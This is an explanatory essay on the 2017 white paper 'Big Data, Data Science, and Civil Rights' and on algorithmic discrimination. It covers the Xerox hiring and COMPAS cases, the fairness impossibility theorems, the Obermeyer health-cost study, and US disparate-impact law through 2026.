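# "Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights": the 2017 white paper by Barocas, Bradley, Honavar and Provost

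## What is the white paper, and why was it written in 2017?

*Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* is an eight-page white paper by Solon Barocas, Elizabeth Bradley, Vasant Honavar and Foster Provost on discrimination by computer systems that learn from data. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 9 June 2017. Lenders, employers, police departments, courts and colleges had come to rely on such systems for decisions about people, and the four authors wanted computing researchers to study the resulting unfairness. The paper recommends research for others to do and contains no experiments or new data.

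The white paper was published by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which gathers researchers to propose long-range directions for computing and then takes the proposals to funders. The CCC has worked since 2006 within the Computing Research Association, a US body for computing departments and laboratories. It is funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that supports academic research. Mackoul (2026), in *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*, names researchers, industry and policymakers as the readers of CCC reports, and describes the white papers as expert recommendations made without a full workshop. An NSF grant also supported the 2017 white paper, which carries the usual notice that its opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the NSF's. The CCC was therefore advising its own funder, among others, on further research spending, which explains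 why the paper uses the word "investment" where a journal article would say "future work".

Barocas, who studies the ethics and law of machine learning, was then a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. Bradley was a professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder who had worked on chaotic systems. Honavar worked on machine learning at Pennsylvania State University, and Provost taught data science at New York University's business school. None of them was a lawyer, though Barocas had co-written a widely read law review article on the subject.

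Their thesis is that data-driven decisions can discriminate without anyone intending it, that such decisions were spreading into every part of life, and that a coherent research agenda for dealing with this was only beginning to emerge. They proposed one with five areas:

1. Finding out whether a model shows "objectionable bias".
2. Building fairness into the methods of machine learning.
3. Giving people more insight into automated decisions about them, and more control over the data behind those decisions.
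4. Looking beyond the algorithm for sources of unfairness, in the human choices that set up the prediction task.
5. Training scholars who know both data science and civil rights.

The CCC announced the paper on 27 June in a blog post of the same title (Wright, 2017). The post's list omits the third area, but the paper's abstract includes all five, so this looks like an oversight.

Barocas and colleagues expected little progress unless somebody changed the incentives, and they named three obstacles. Most computer scientists do not understand fairness and civil rights in any depth, civil-rights scholars generally do not know enough data science to make progress, and the field does not broadly accept the key questions as important research problems. Barocas and colleagues cite no evidence for these claims, though the first two are hard to doubt. The third matters most in a paper aimed at funders,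 because researchers presumably avoid questions that their reviewers do not count as research. But it was already becoming less true when the paper was written. The paper's footnotes list three technical papers from 2016 and 2017 on conflicts between definitions of fairness.

### A hiring example

The white paper opens with two cases of data science working well. One of them, the software Xerox used to hire call-centre staff, is a convenient introduction to the subject's vocabulary.

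Call-centre workers quit often, and Xerox wanted to know which applicants would stay. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013), Xerox screened tens of thousands of applicants with software from a startup called Evolv, which compared each applicant with a profile drawn from the job records of many similar workers. Those records are the *training data*, the past examples from which a model learns. The *target variable* is what the developers want to predict, here whether a worker stays. A *label* is the recorded value of that variable for a past worker, such as "left after two months" or "still there after two years". The *features* are the other things the developers know about a person, such as work history or test answers. A learning algorithm searches for features associated with staying and produces a *model* that scores new applicants.

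Some results were surprising. Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported that earlier call-centre experience hardly mattered, and that a retail background helped unless the applicant had been a cashier or worked in a restaurant. A short commute counted strongly in an applicant's favour, since people who lived nearby were less likely to quit early.

The commute raises a legal question. US statutes forbid employers to discriminate on *protected characteristics*, among them race, sex, religion, age and disability. If a manager told the developers to mark down black applicants, that would be intentional discrimination, which falls under *disparate treatment*, or treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate treatment is illegal even when accurate statistics seem to support it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, explains in *Big Data*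 (2016) that a lender may not refuse single people even if the data show that they repay less often than married people.

Now suppose that nobody mentions race, and the employer simply rejects everyone who lives more than half an hour away. Take some invented numbers. The call centre stands in a mostly white suburb, and 100 white and 100 black people apply. Of the white applicants 60 live close enough; of the black applicants, 30 do. The rule passes white applicants at twice the rate of black ones, because the commute is acting as a *proxy*, a measured feature that stands in for something else, in this case race. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral rule like this can be unlawful because of its effect, with no bad intent anywhere. It is not automatically unlawful, though. The employer can answer that the rule serves a legitimate business need, and the dispute then turns on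 whether some less discriminatory rule would serve that need as well. (The FTC sets out this test for lending; the test for employment has the same general shape.)

The white paper's source for the Xerox story is a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* article. According to a passage quoted in a 2013 blog post, *From What Distance is Discrimination Acceptable?*, Evolv knew that employees who lived farther from work quit more often, but left this out of its US scoring because it could be linked to race. The blogger adds that by 2013 Evolv was promoting the same finding to clients. Barocas and colleagues used only the article's favorable claims, that software now made the hiring decisions for 48,700 jobs and had cut attrition by a fifth. They left out the example of commuting distance, which was the best illustration of their own thesis.

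The situation they described as "now" was also nearly five years old. By 2017 the call-centre business had separated from Xerox and become Conduent. The U.S. Department of Labor later alleged that the company had discriminated against applicants between March 2013 and March 2015, in breach of an order that bars federal contractors from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Conduent agreed to bring its personnel practices into compliance. Xerox was using Evolv's software during at least part of that period, but the allegation about its hiring does not show that the scoring software was at fault, so this is not a proven case of algorithmic discrimination.

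### What became of Watson

The other success story has held up less well. Barocas and colleagues wrote that Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had helped doctors identify treatment strategies for cancer. Their source was an October 2016 segment of the programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News promoted the segment in *A.I. making a difference in cancer care*, which cited an analysis of more than 1,000 patients. The work came from the University of North Carolina's cancer centre, UNC Lineberger, which was combining genetic data from tumours with Watson's searches of millions of medical papers.

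It did not become a lasting product. The oncologists had taken Watson for an answer machine, while IBM's engineers were frustrated by messy genetic data full of gaps, according to the Advisory Board's (2021) summary of *New York Times* reporting. "We talked past each other for about a year," said Norman Sharpless, who had run the cancer centre. His remark fairly describes the problem in the white paper's fifth area. IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics in 2020. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall* adds that a sister product, Watson for Oncology, ended that year too, and that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had dropped a third Watson project after spending $62 million on it. The MD Anderson news was out by February 2017, four months before the white paper.

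Watson for Oncology had a problem with its training labels, which recorded what some doctors would have done rather than how any patient fared. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a report by the health news site STAT published in Scientific American, found that the system's advice was based on recommendations entered by a couple of dozen physicians at one New York hospital. STAT later obtained internal IBM slides, summarised in KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, which showed that engineers had trained the system on a small number of invented cases, using the opinions of a few specialists for each cancer as the answers. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data business of Watson Health to a private equity firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets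 to private equity firm*).

The white paper's argument doesn't depend on either story. They were meant to persuade readers that the technology worked and was therefore worth worrying about. The story about Watson relied on television.

### Three years of warnings

American civil-rights groups had been raising concerns about big data since early 2014. On 27 February that year, 14 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, released the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. They asked for limits on high-tech profiling, fairness in automated decisions, respect for constitutional protections, individual control of personal information, and a right to correct inaccurate data. They warned that automated systems that don't account for existing disparities can easily reinforce them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' press release, *Civil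 and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), called the principles the first public statement by national civil-rights organisations about how big data and privacy issues affect the communities they represent.

The timing was deliberate, since the White House was halfway through a 90-day review of big data. Civil-rights leaders used the review to complain about employers who rate applicants by where they live, and PBS described discrimination as a concern that officials had not expected. President Obama's advisers included it in the resulting report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), writing that the technology could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections". They feared a digital version of redlining, the old practice of banks refusing to lend in whole neighbourhoods, and they distinguished deliberate from inadvertent discrimination. Their example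 of the latter was a Boston app that detected potholes through drivers' smartphones. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to own a smartphone, so the app would have directed road repairs towards richer districts. The city noticed in time and gave the app to its road inspectors first.

Moritz Hardt and Barocas organised a workshop on *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* for 12 December 2014 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They presented it as an answer to the White House's call for technical expertise and further research. They asked what a formal definition of fairness would look like and whether outsiders could test an existing model for compliance with a policy. Provost sat on the closing panel, according to the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's post *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* on her blog, mathbabe (2014). The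 workshop held its fifth meeting in 2018.

The deepest of the earlier works is the law review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), which examines Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the part that covers employment. An employer whose model has absorbed bias from old records usually doesn't intend to discriminate, so a rejected applicant has to rely on disparate impact. But case law and federal guidelines let an employer justify a practice as a business necessity if it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find such predictors. The half-hour rule would probably survive, because workers who live farther away do quit more often. Unless the applicant can show that the correlation is spurious, Title VII would "appear to bless" the practice, even where the correlation reflects past prejudice. Barocas and Selbst did not expect a technical fix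 either. Often there is no obvious way to remove past discrimination from the data. Correcting a model's results afterwards is legally contentious, because one tradition in discrimination law objects to classifying people by race at all, while another aims to end the subordination of groups. An applicant might still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, but finding an alternative to a learned model probably means building rival models, which is work for computer scientists.

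Two more government reports followed in 2016. In January, the FTC explained how existing statutes apply to big data and gave companies four questions to ask themselves: how representative their data are, whether their models account for bias, how accurate their predictions are, and whether relying on those predictions raises fairness concerns. The FTC also noted that some participants at its 2014 workshop thought the worries were overstated or not new. In May, the White House published a report on big data and civil rights with case studies in credit, employment, education and criminal justice. According to ExecutiveGov, the report's stated aim was to prompt research and action, not to offer remedies. O'Neil's blog, mathbabe (2016), in *White House report on big data and civil rights*, reproduces the passage most relevant here, which calls for research on auditing algorithms, on the elements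 of transparency, and on algorithms designed to be fair.

In January 2017 the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, issued seven principles. Its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) lists awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Under the strictest of these, accountability, an institution should answer for its algorithm's decisions even if it cannot explain in detail how the algorithm reached them. The council's chair, Stuart Shapiro, conceded in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased results.

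### What the white paper added

The white paper added less substance than its urgent tone suggests. The 2016 White House report had already called for research on auditing, fair algorithms and transparency, and ExecutiveGov lists cross-training among that report's recommendations. Together these cover four of the white paper's five areas, at least in outline. The remaining area, the fourth, is the human choices behind a prediction task, which had the least precedent in the government reports. The FTC mentioned "defining the problem" as one of several stages where bias can enter, and Barocas and colleagues gave the subject its own section.

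The larger difference is the audience. The civil-rights coalition had addressed companies and government, the FTC had addressed firms, and the ACM council had addressed the people who build, use and regulate the systems. The white paper addressed computing researchers and their funders, and it used the three obstacles to explain why the needed work was not getting done. A principle that requires an institution to test its model for discriminatory harm is of limited use if nobody has worked out how to run the test, which was still largely the case in 2017.

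According to Wright, the CCC had been preparing a batch of white papers over the previous couple of months and was slowly releasing them, which may explain the 2017 date. The Obama administration, which had sponsored much of the discussion, left office that January, but the paper does not say that it was written to keep the subject alive.

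## How does the paper say a model comes to discriminate, and how could anyone tell?

Barocas and colleagues warn that a model with no information about race can still be biased against one race, so the obvious check, looking for race among the model's features, proves very little. They describe four ways such a model can become biased.

"Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights" describes four ways a model can come to discriminate. One is through a proxy for race, such as the commute to the call centre. Deleting race from the data does not help while home addresses remain in it. The other three are problems with the training data. The sample may leave out part of the population. It may cover everybody in the right proportions but still include too few members of a minority for the algorithm to learn how they differ. The labels may also record the prejudice of the people who made the earlier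 decisions.

The problem of small minorities is the least intuitive, because nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose a call centre has records of 1,000 past workers, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Among the majority, a string of short jobs is a good sign that a person will quit, and a rule using it classifies 80% of them correctly. Minority workers could mostly get only temporary work, so the same rule is right for just 40% of them. Overall it is right for 720 + 40 = 760 people, or 76%. The opposite rule would be right for only 240 people, 60 from the minority and 180 from the majority. An algorithm that picks one rule for everybody will therefore pick the one that suits the majority. Its overall accuracy of 76% looks respectable, so someone would have to break the results down by group to notice the problem. A more flexible model could learn a separate rule for the minority,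 but it would have only 100 examples to learn from.

Prejudiced labels cause discrimination in a different way. If managers used to turn down good black applicants, a model trained on their decisions will penalize whatever traits set those applicants apart, possibly including ones that make people good at the job. Barocas and colleagues think this kind of bias could be more harmful than deliberate bias because developers so easily overlook it.

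### Why the usual test misses the error

Developers normally set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count how often it is right on the part they held back. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against a skewed sample.

Suppose the call centre has recruited only through a smartphone app. It trains the model on 800 of its 1,000 past workers and tests it on the other 200. The model is right about 180 of them, so the developers report 90% accuracy. The company then opens its hiring to everybody. Of the next 1,000 applicants, 300 do not own smartphones, and the model is right about only 60% of those.

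| | Tested | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out workers (all with smartphones) | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| New applicants with smartphones | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| New applicants without | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| All new applicants | 1,000 | 810 | 81% |

People without smartphones are 30% of the applicants but account for 120 of the 190 errors. The test could not have revealed this, because all 200 people in it had smartphones. Testing 20,000 workers from the same app would only have confirmed the 90% figure more precisely.

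Bad labels make the test unreliable even when the sample is perfect. Police data are the standard example. Developers often use arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrests are a racially skewed record of who commits it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that developers usually take their test labels from the same source. The score then measures how well the model predicts arrests and doesn't show when the model is wrong about crime.

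The remedy is to test the model on fresh, correctly labelled data from the people it will be used to assess. Such data is hard to get in hiring, since nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have stayed in the job.

### The choices before the algorithm

Most of these problems enter before anyone runs a learning algorithm. The white paper calls this stage *problem formulation*, and breaks it into five choices. For the call centre they might go like this:

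1. The instances, meaning whom or what to model. The company wants to judge applicants, but its records describe employees.
2. The target variable. "A good worker" could mean one who stays a year, resolves many calls or pleases customers, and each definition would rank the applicants differently.
3. The labels. If the records say only "left", they lump together people who found something better and people whom a hostile supervisor drove out.
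4. The sample, such as which years and which sites to include.
5. The features, where the commute comes in.

A bad target variable can do harm even if the model predicts it perfectly. Passi and Barocas give the example of colleges that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A college can give one needy student a $20,000 scholarship, or split it among four richer students who will each pay the remaining $15,000. Splitting it brings in $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model helps the college move aid more efficiently to students who need it less.

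According to the white paper, such choices rarely get fixed because developers make many of them early and quickly, before they know whether the project will succeed. By the time it does, people take the early decisions for granted and rarely re-examine them critically.

Barocas and colleagues add that a system which keeps learning can magnify a small initial bias, because its own decisions determine what data it gets next. They don't work through an example, but a simple one shows the effect. Two districts might have equal crime, while by chance the records show 55 incidents in one and 45 in the other. A model sends the police patrol to whichever district has more recorded crime, and the patrol records only what it finds there. After another 100 recorded incidents, the totals are 155 and 45, and the first district's share has risen from 55% to 78%. If the police instead split their patrols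 in proportion to the records, the share would on average stay at 55%, so new data would neither increase the bias nor correct it.

### What happened at a car-finance company

Passi and Barocas studied how data scientists make these choices. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American internet company, which they call DataVector, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. Their case study is a subsidiary, "CarCorp", which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

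Nobody was quite sure what made a lead high-quality. The business team decided it meant a lead that the particular dealer could finance, so the task became matching people to dealers. But few dealers shared their lending decisions with CarCorp, so there was too little data to learn from. The team then turned to credit scores, but it had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which different suppliers had divided at different points. The business analysts then said it was accepted wisdom in the market that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the task became sorting people into those above 500 and those below. Many leads fell in the range 476–525, and on these the models did little better than chance. Free tax data by postcode did not help. The team considered buying better data but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without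 buying it first, and the company eventually halted the project.

The team had redefined quality as financeability, then as dealers' decisions, then as a credit score above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, and each link changed who would benefit. Matching borrowers to dealers gives nearly everybody some chance of reaching one, but it reproduces whatever prejudices the dealers already have. The 500 threshold might introduce dealers to borrowers they would have ignored, but it excludes everyone below it, including people whom some dealers would have financed. It isn't obvious which is fairer, and the team never explicitly discussed the question. They chose based on available data, cost and business needs.

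The study quotes the white paper's passage on early choices to support its conclusion, but it also partly corrects that passage. CarCorp's team repeatedly revisited its formulation, though never with fairness in mind. The evidence is limited because it comes from one project that failed before it could affect any borrower, and nobody measured discrimination. The study also isn't independent confirmation, since Barocas co-wrote both papers and Provost commented on a draft of the study.

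### A measured case: cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a case with measured harm. American health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for extra help. One widely used program, typical of software that affects millions of patients, scored patients by predicting what their care would cost. Cost is an attractive target variable because every hospital bill records it and sick people cost more to treat.

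But black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them at the same level of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with equal risk scores and found that the black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled disease. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

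Testing the model against held-out cost records would not have revealed the error, because the costs really were lower. The error was treating cost as a measure of need. According to Chicago Booth, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data for more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. Changing the target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%). This is consistent with the white paper's claim, made two years earlier, that formulation "makes all the difference".

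### What a gap in outcomes proves

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare scores with health, but in most disputes people can see at first only that one group does worse. Disparate impact law starts from that difference in outcomes. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma or a general intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

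Under the statute, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. To defend the practice, the employer must then show that it is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". Even then, the worker can win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

The white paper's example is an employer that makes offers to white applicants "at a rate 20% higher" than to black applicants. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 30 white and 25 black applicants get offers. Perhaps 30 people in each group were qualified, and the process wrongly rejected five of the black applicants. Or perhaps 30 white and 25 black applicants were qualified, and the process made no mistakes. The offers are the same in both cases, and Barocas and colleagues say it can be exceedingly difficult to tell the two apart, especially for somebody who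 cannot see the model or its training data.

Regulators usually judge such a gap by the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, adopted the guidelines with three other federal agencies in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Here the ratio is 25/30, or 0.83, so the example passes. An employer can select white applicants at a rate up to 25% higher than the rate for black applicants and still pass. That 25% is relative to the lower rate, so a gap of 20 percentage points can fail. For example, offers to 50% of white and 30% of black applicants give a ratio of 0.60, which is below the threshold.

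The rule is only a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically, and a larger one may not if the numbers are tiny. Chance alone would often produce a gap like 30% against 25% with 100 applicants in each group, but only about once in 80 times with 1,000 in each. Under the guidelines, agencies look first at the whole hiring process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they will usually not examine a scoring tool inside it. The EEOC's technical document *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements might apply to AI hiring tools.

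### What an audit can establish

In 2017, most research on bias in deployed systems consisted of outsiders testing them without the owners' help. In such an *algorithmic audit*, researchers might submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the name. If the results differ consistently over many pairs, researchers can conclude that the name caused the difference, even without access to the code.

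It doesn't explain why the name mattered, though, and it can miss proxies. The call centre's half-hour rule would pass the test, since two applicants with the same address get the same answer whatever their names. To catch it, an auditor would need to know the race and results of real applicants (60% against 30%, a ratio of 0.5), and the employer normally holds that information. Outsiders can also test only systems that accept their inputs, which is why Barocas and colleagues found that web services dominated the early audits. A defendant's risk score or a bank's credit model is much harder to access.

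"Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights" therefore calls for research on internal audits, in which an organisation examines its own model or lets outsiders examine it, and on whether these need different methods. Better access helped in the health study, where researchers had risk scores and medical evidence for the same patients, so they could tell which of the two explanations for a disparity was right and find its source.

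New York City has made some inspection compulsory. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. But these audits focus on ratios like those above, which can show a gap without showing whether the tool or the applicant pool produced it.

### Where the law stands in 2026

The federal government has turned against disparate impact, the doctrine that gave such ratios their legal force. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which makes it US policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible and tells agencies to give enforcement low priority. The order argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will balance their workforces by race, and that doing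 so is itself discrimination. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact parts of its rules for recipients of federal funds.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made a more detailed case on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that a disparity matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, "business necessity" requires only that a practice be rational or helpful for a valid purpose, and tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. The office says workers must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well. They cannot meet this burden if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

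The office's best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which shows that the incentive worrying the administration is real. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that doing so was itself unlawful discrimination.

The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) defends disparate-impact liability. It argues that disparities alone have never been illegal, only unjustified practices that cause them, and that removing a pointless barrier helps applicants of every race whom it shut out. Its examples of such barriers include limits on commuting distance and AI reviews of résumés. The centre also stresses that the opinion binds only executive agencies. Courts must still apply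 the statute, and workers can still bring their own suits, as Zheliabovskii notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026).

The critics seem to be right about the text, since "necessity" is a strange word for Congress to have chosen if it meant "helpful". If courts adopted the office's reading, hardly any learned model would fail the test, because a model that predicts anything useful to the employer is rational. Barocas and Selbst had worried that existing law would excuse most such models, and the office's reading would make that almost certain.

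It would also make the white paper's programme legally awkward. The office holds that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that audits its model, finds a gap and drops the commute feature to narrow it might therefore be discriminating intentionally. Yet the office also infers discrimination when an employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. It is hard to see how an employer could safely either drop the feature or keep it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported in June that the opinion was complicating decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

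Agencies have been carrying out the policy. In July the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules. That month the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency needs the reports to find patterns of discrimination. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

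The same month, the EEOC moved to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove the government's standard for measuring disparate impact but would not change Title VII.

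## What does the paper ask of fair and explainable models?

Developers can train a model to be fair only if someone has defined fairness mathematically. Researchers had proposed several definitions by 2017, and Barocas and colleagues compare four of them.

*Group parity*, which most researchers call demographic or statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable outcomes in every group. *Equal opportunity*, a term from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires only that the model accept qualified people at the same rate in every group (equal *true positive rates*). *Equal error rates* is stricter, because the model must also accept unqualified people at the same rate in every group. *Individual fairness* concerns individuals rather than groups.

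Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in one group and 30 in the other would repay it. A lender with perfect foresight approves those 90 people. This satisfies equal opportunity and equal error rates, since the lender makes no errors, but it fails group parity because the lender approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other. To reach parity at 45 loans per group, the lender would have to refuse 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who would default.

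Barocas and colleagues describe individual fairness as making the assessment of each person as accurate as possible, which is why they see a tension with group parity. The term usually means, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) define it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, that similar people receive similar treatment, with a measure of similarity designed for the task. A bank that refuses everybody meets this second definition without assessing anyone accurately. Whoever designs the measure must also make the hardest decisions, such as whether two applicants with the same income but different postcodes are similar.

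### The COMPAS dispute

The white paper's example of unequal errors is COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly for deciding whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, then searched court and jail records for new offences in the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more ("medium" or "high") as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

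| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants, because those who stayed out of trouble were nearly twice as likely to get a medium or high score as white defendants who did. Northpointe replied that the bottom row was the right test, because a medium or high score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race, so judges could rely on it. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the defendants whom the software wrongly classified as future criminals.

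Both sides' calculations were roughly correct. A later check, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the bottom row of the table but has little effect on the two rows of errors, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The white paper overstates that finding by describing the harm from false positives as "unwarranted incarceration". ProPublica's error rates compare scores with later offences and don't measure how many people were kept in jail because of a wrong score.

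### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the dispute had no technical solution. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs in a group:

- *p*, the *base rate*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. This was Northpointe's test.
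- *FNR*, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders whom the model fails to flag.
- *FPR*, the *false positive rate*, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model wrongly flags. This was ProPublica's main complaint.

They always obey the equation

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

It follows from simple counting. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

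| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the model flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the model flags (so that 60% reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders it flags | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The model misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its warnings are equally reliable, yet someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a warning in the first group as in the second. Nobody built that difference into the model; it follows from the groups' different rates of reoffending.

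We could insist on equal errors instead, say an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 40% in each group. The model would then flag 400 people in the first group, of whom 300 reoffend, and 320 in the second, of whom 180 do. A flag would be right 75% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to consider race when reading the score, which ProPublica did not want.

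The difference in base rates could account for roughly three quarters of the real COMPAS gap in false positive rates. For all defendants together, the PPV was 0.61 and the FNR 37%. If both groups had those figures, base rates of 51% and 39% would produce false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance remained even at a higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which critics thought was too low.

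Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. A score of 0.7, for example, should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in each group. The average score for reoffenders should also be the same in each group, as should the average score for non-reoffenders. These conditions can all hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, and they can all approximately hold only if one of those two things is approximately true. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a human judge would not remove the conflict.

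The theorems don't determine which condition to give up, and I doubt the same choice is right for every use of a score. When a high score leads to a longer sentence, a false positive harms the defendant. Chouldechova points out that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help in avoiding another offence, in which case a false positive may benefit the person scored.

### What the field disagreed about

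According to Barocas and colleagues, some researchers accepted that there were hard trade-offs between definitions of fairness. Others wondered whether data scientists simply needed incentives to collect more data, both examples and features. A more sceptical group doubted that testing a model against existing data could establish fairness at all.

More data would help, up to a point. If the model in the example improved to a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, its false positive rates would fall to 10% and about 4%, so it would wrongly flag far fewer people. The gap between the groups would shrink from 23 percentage points to under 6. But the first group's rate would still be 2.3 times the second's, and that ratio would hold until the predictions became perfect. COMPAS's predictions of general reoffending were right only 61% of the time.

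The sceptics' objection is more fundamental, because every number in this dispute depends on recorded offences. If 40% of each group reoffended, but the police caught 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates would be 36% and 24%. A model that predicted these records perfectly would have no false positives or false negatives when measured against them, so it would pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. But it would flag 90% of the actual reoffenders in the first group and only 60% in the second.

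Barocas and colleagues mention a "much more aggressive strategy" for such cases, which is to assume that the real distribution of qualities is far more equal than the data suggest. If the true base rates are equal, the impossibility results no longer apply. But the biased records cannot show how far to correct them. Somebody has to bring in outside evidence, as the researchers in the health-care study did with medical measurements, or make a political judgement and defend it. Barocas and colleagues call for a more open debate with a wider range of people, which seems right, but they do not say who should decide if the debate ends without agreement.

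### Fairness methods need to know people's race

The white paper points out the paradox that most methods for making a model fair require data on each person's group, which an organisation could easily use to discriminate on purpose. Companies might also refuse to collect it because of the cost or the intrusion on privacy, or because asking could look like an admission of wrongdoing.

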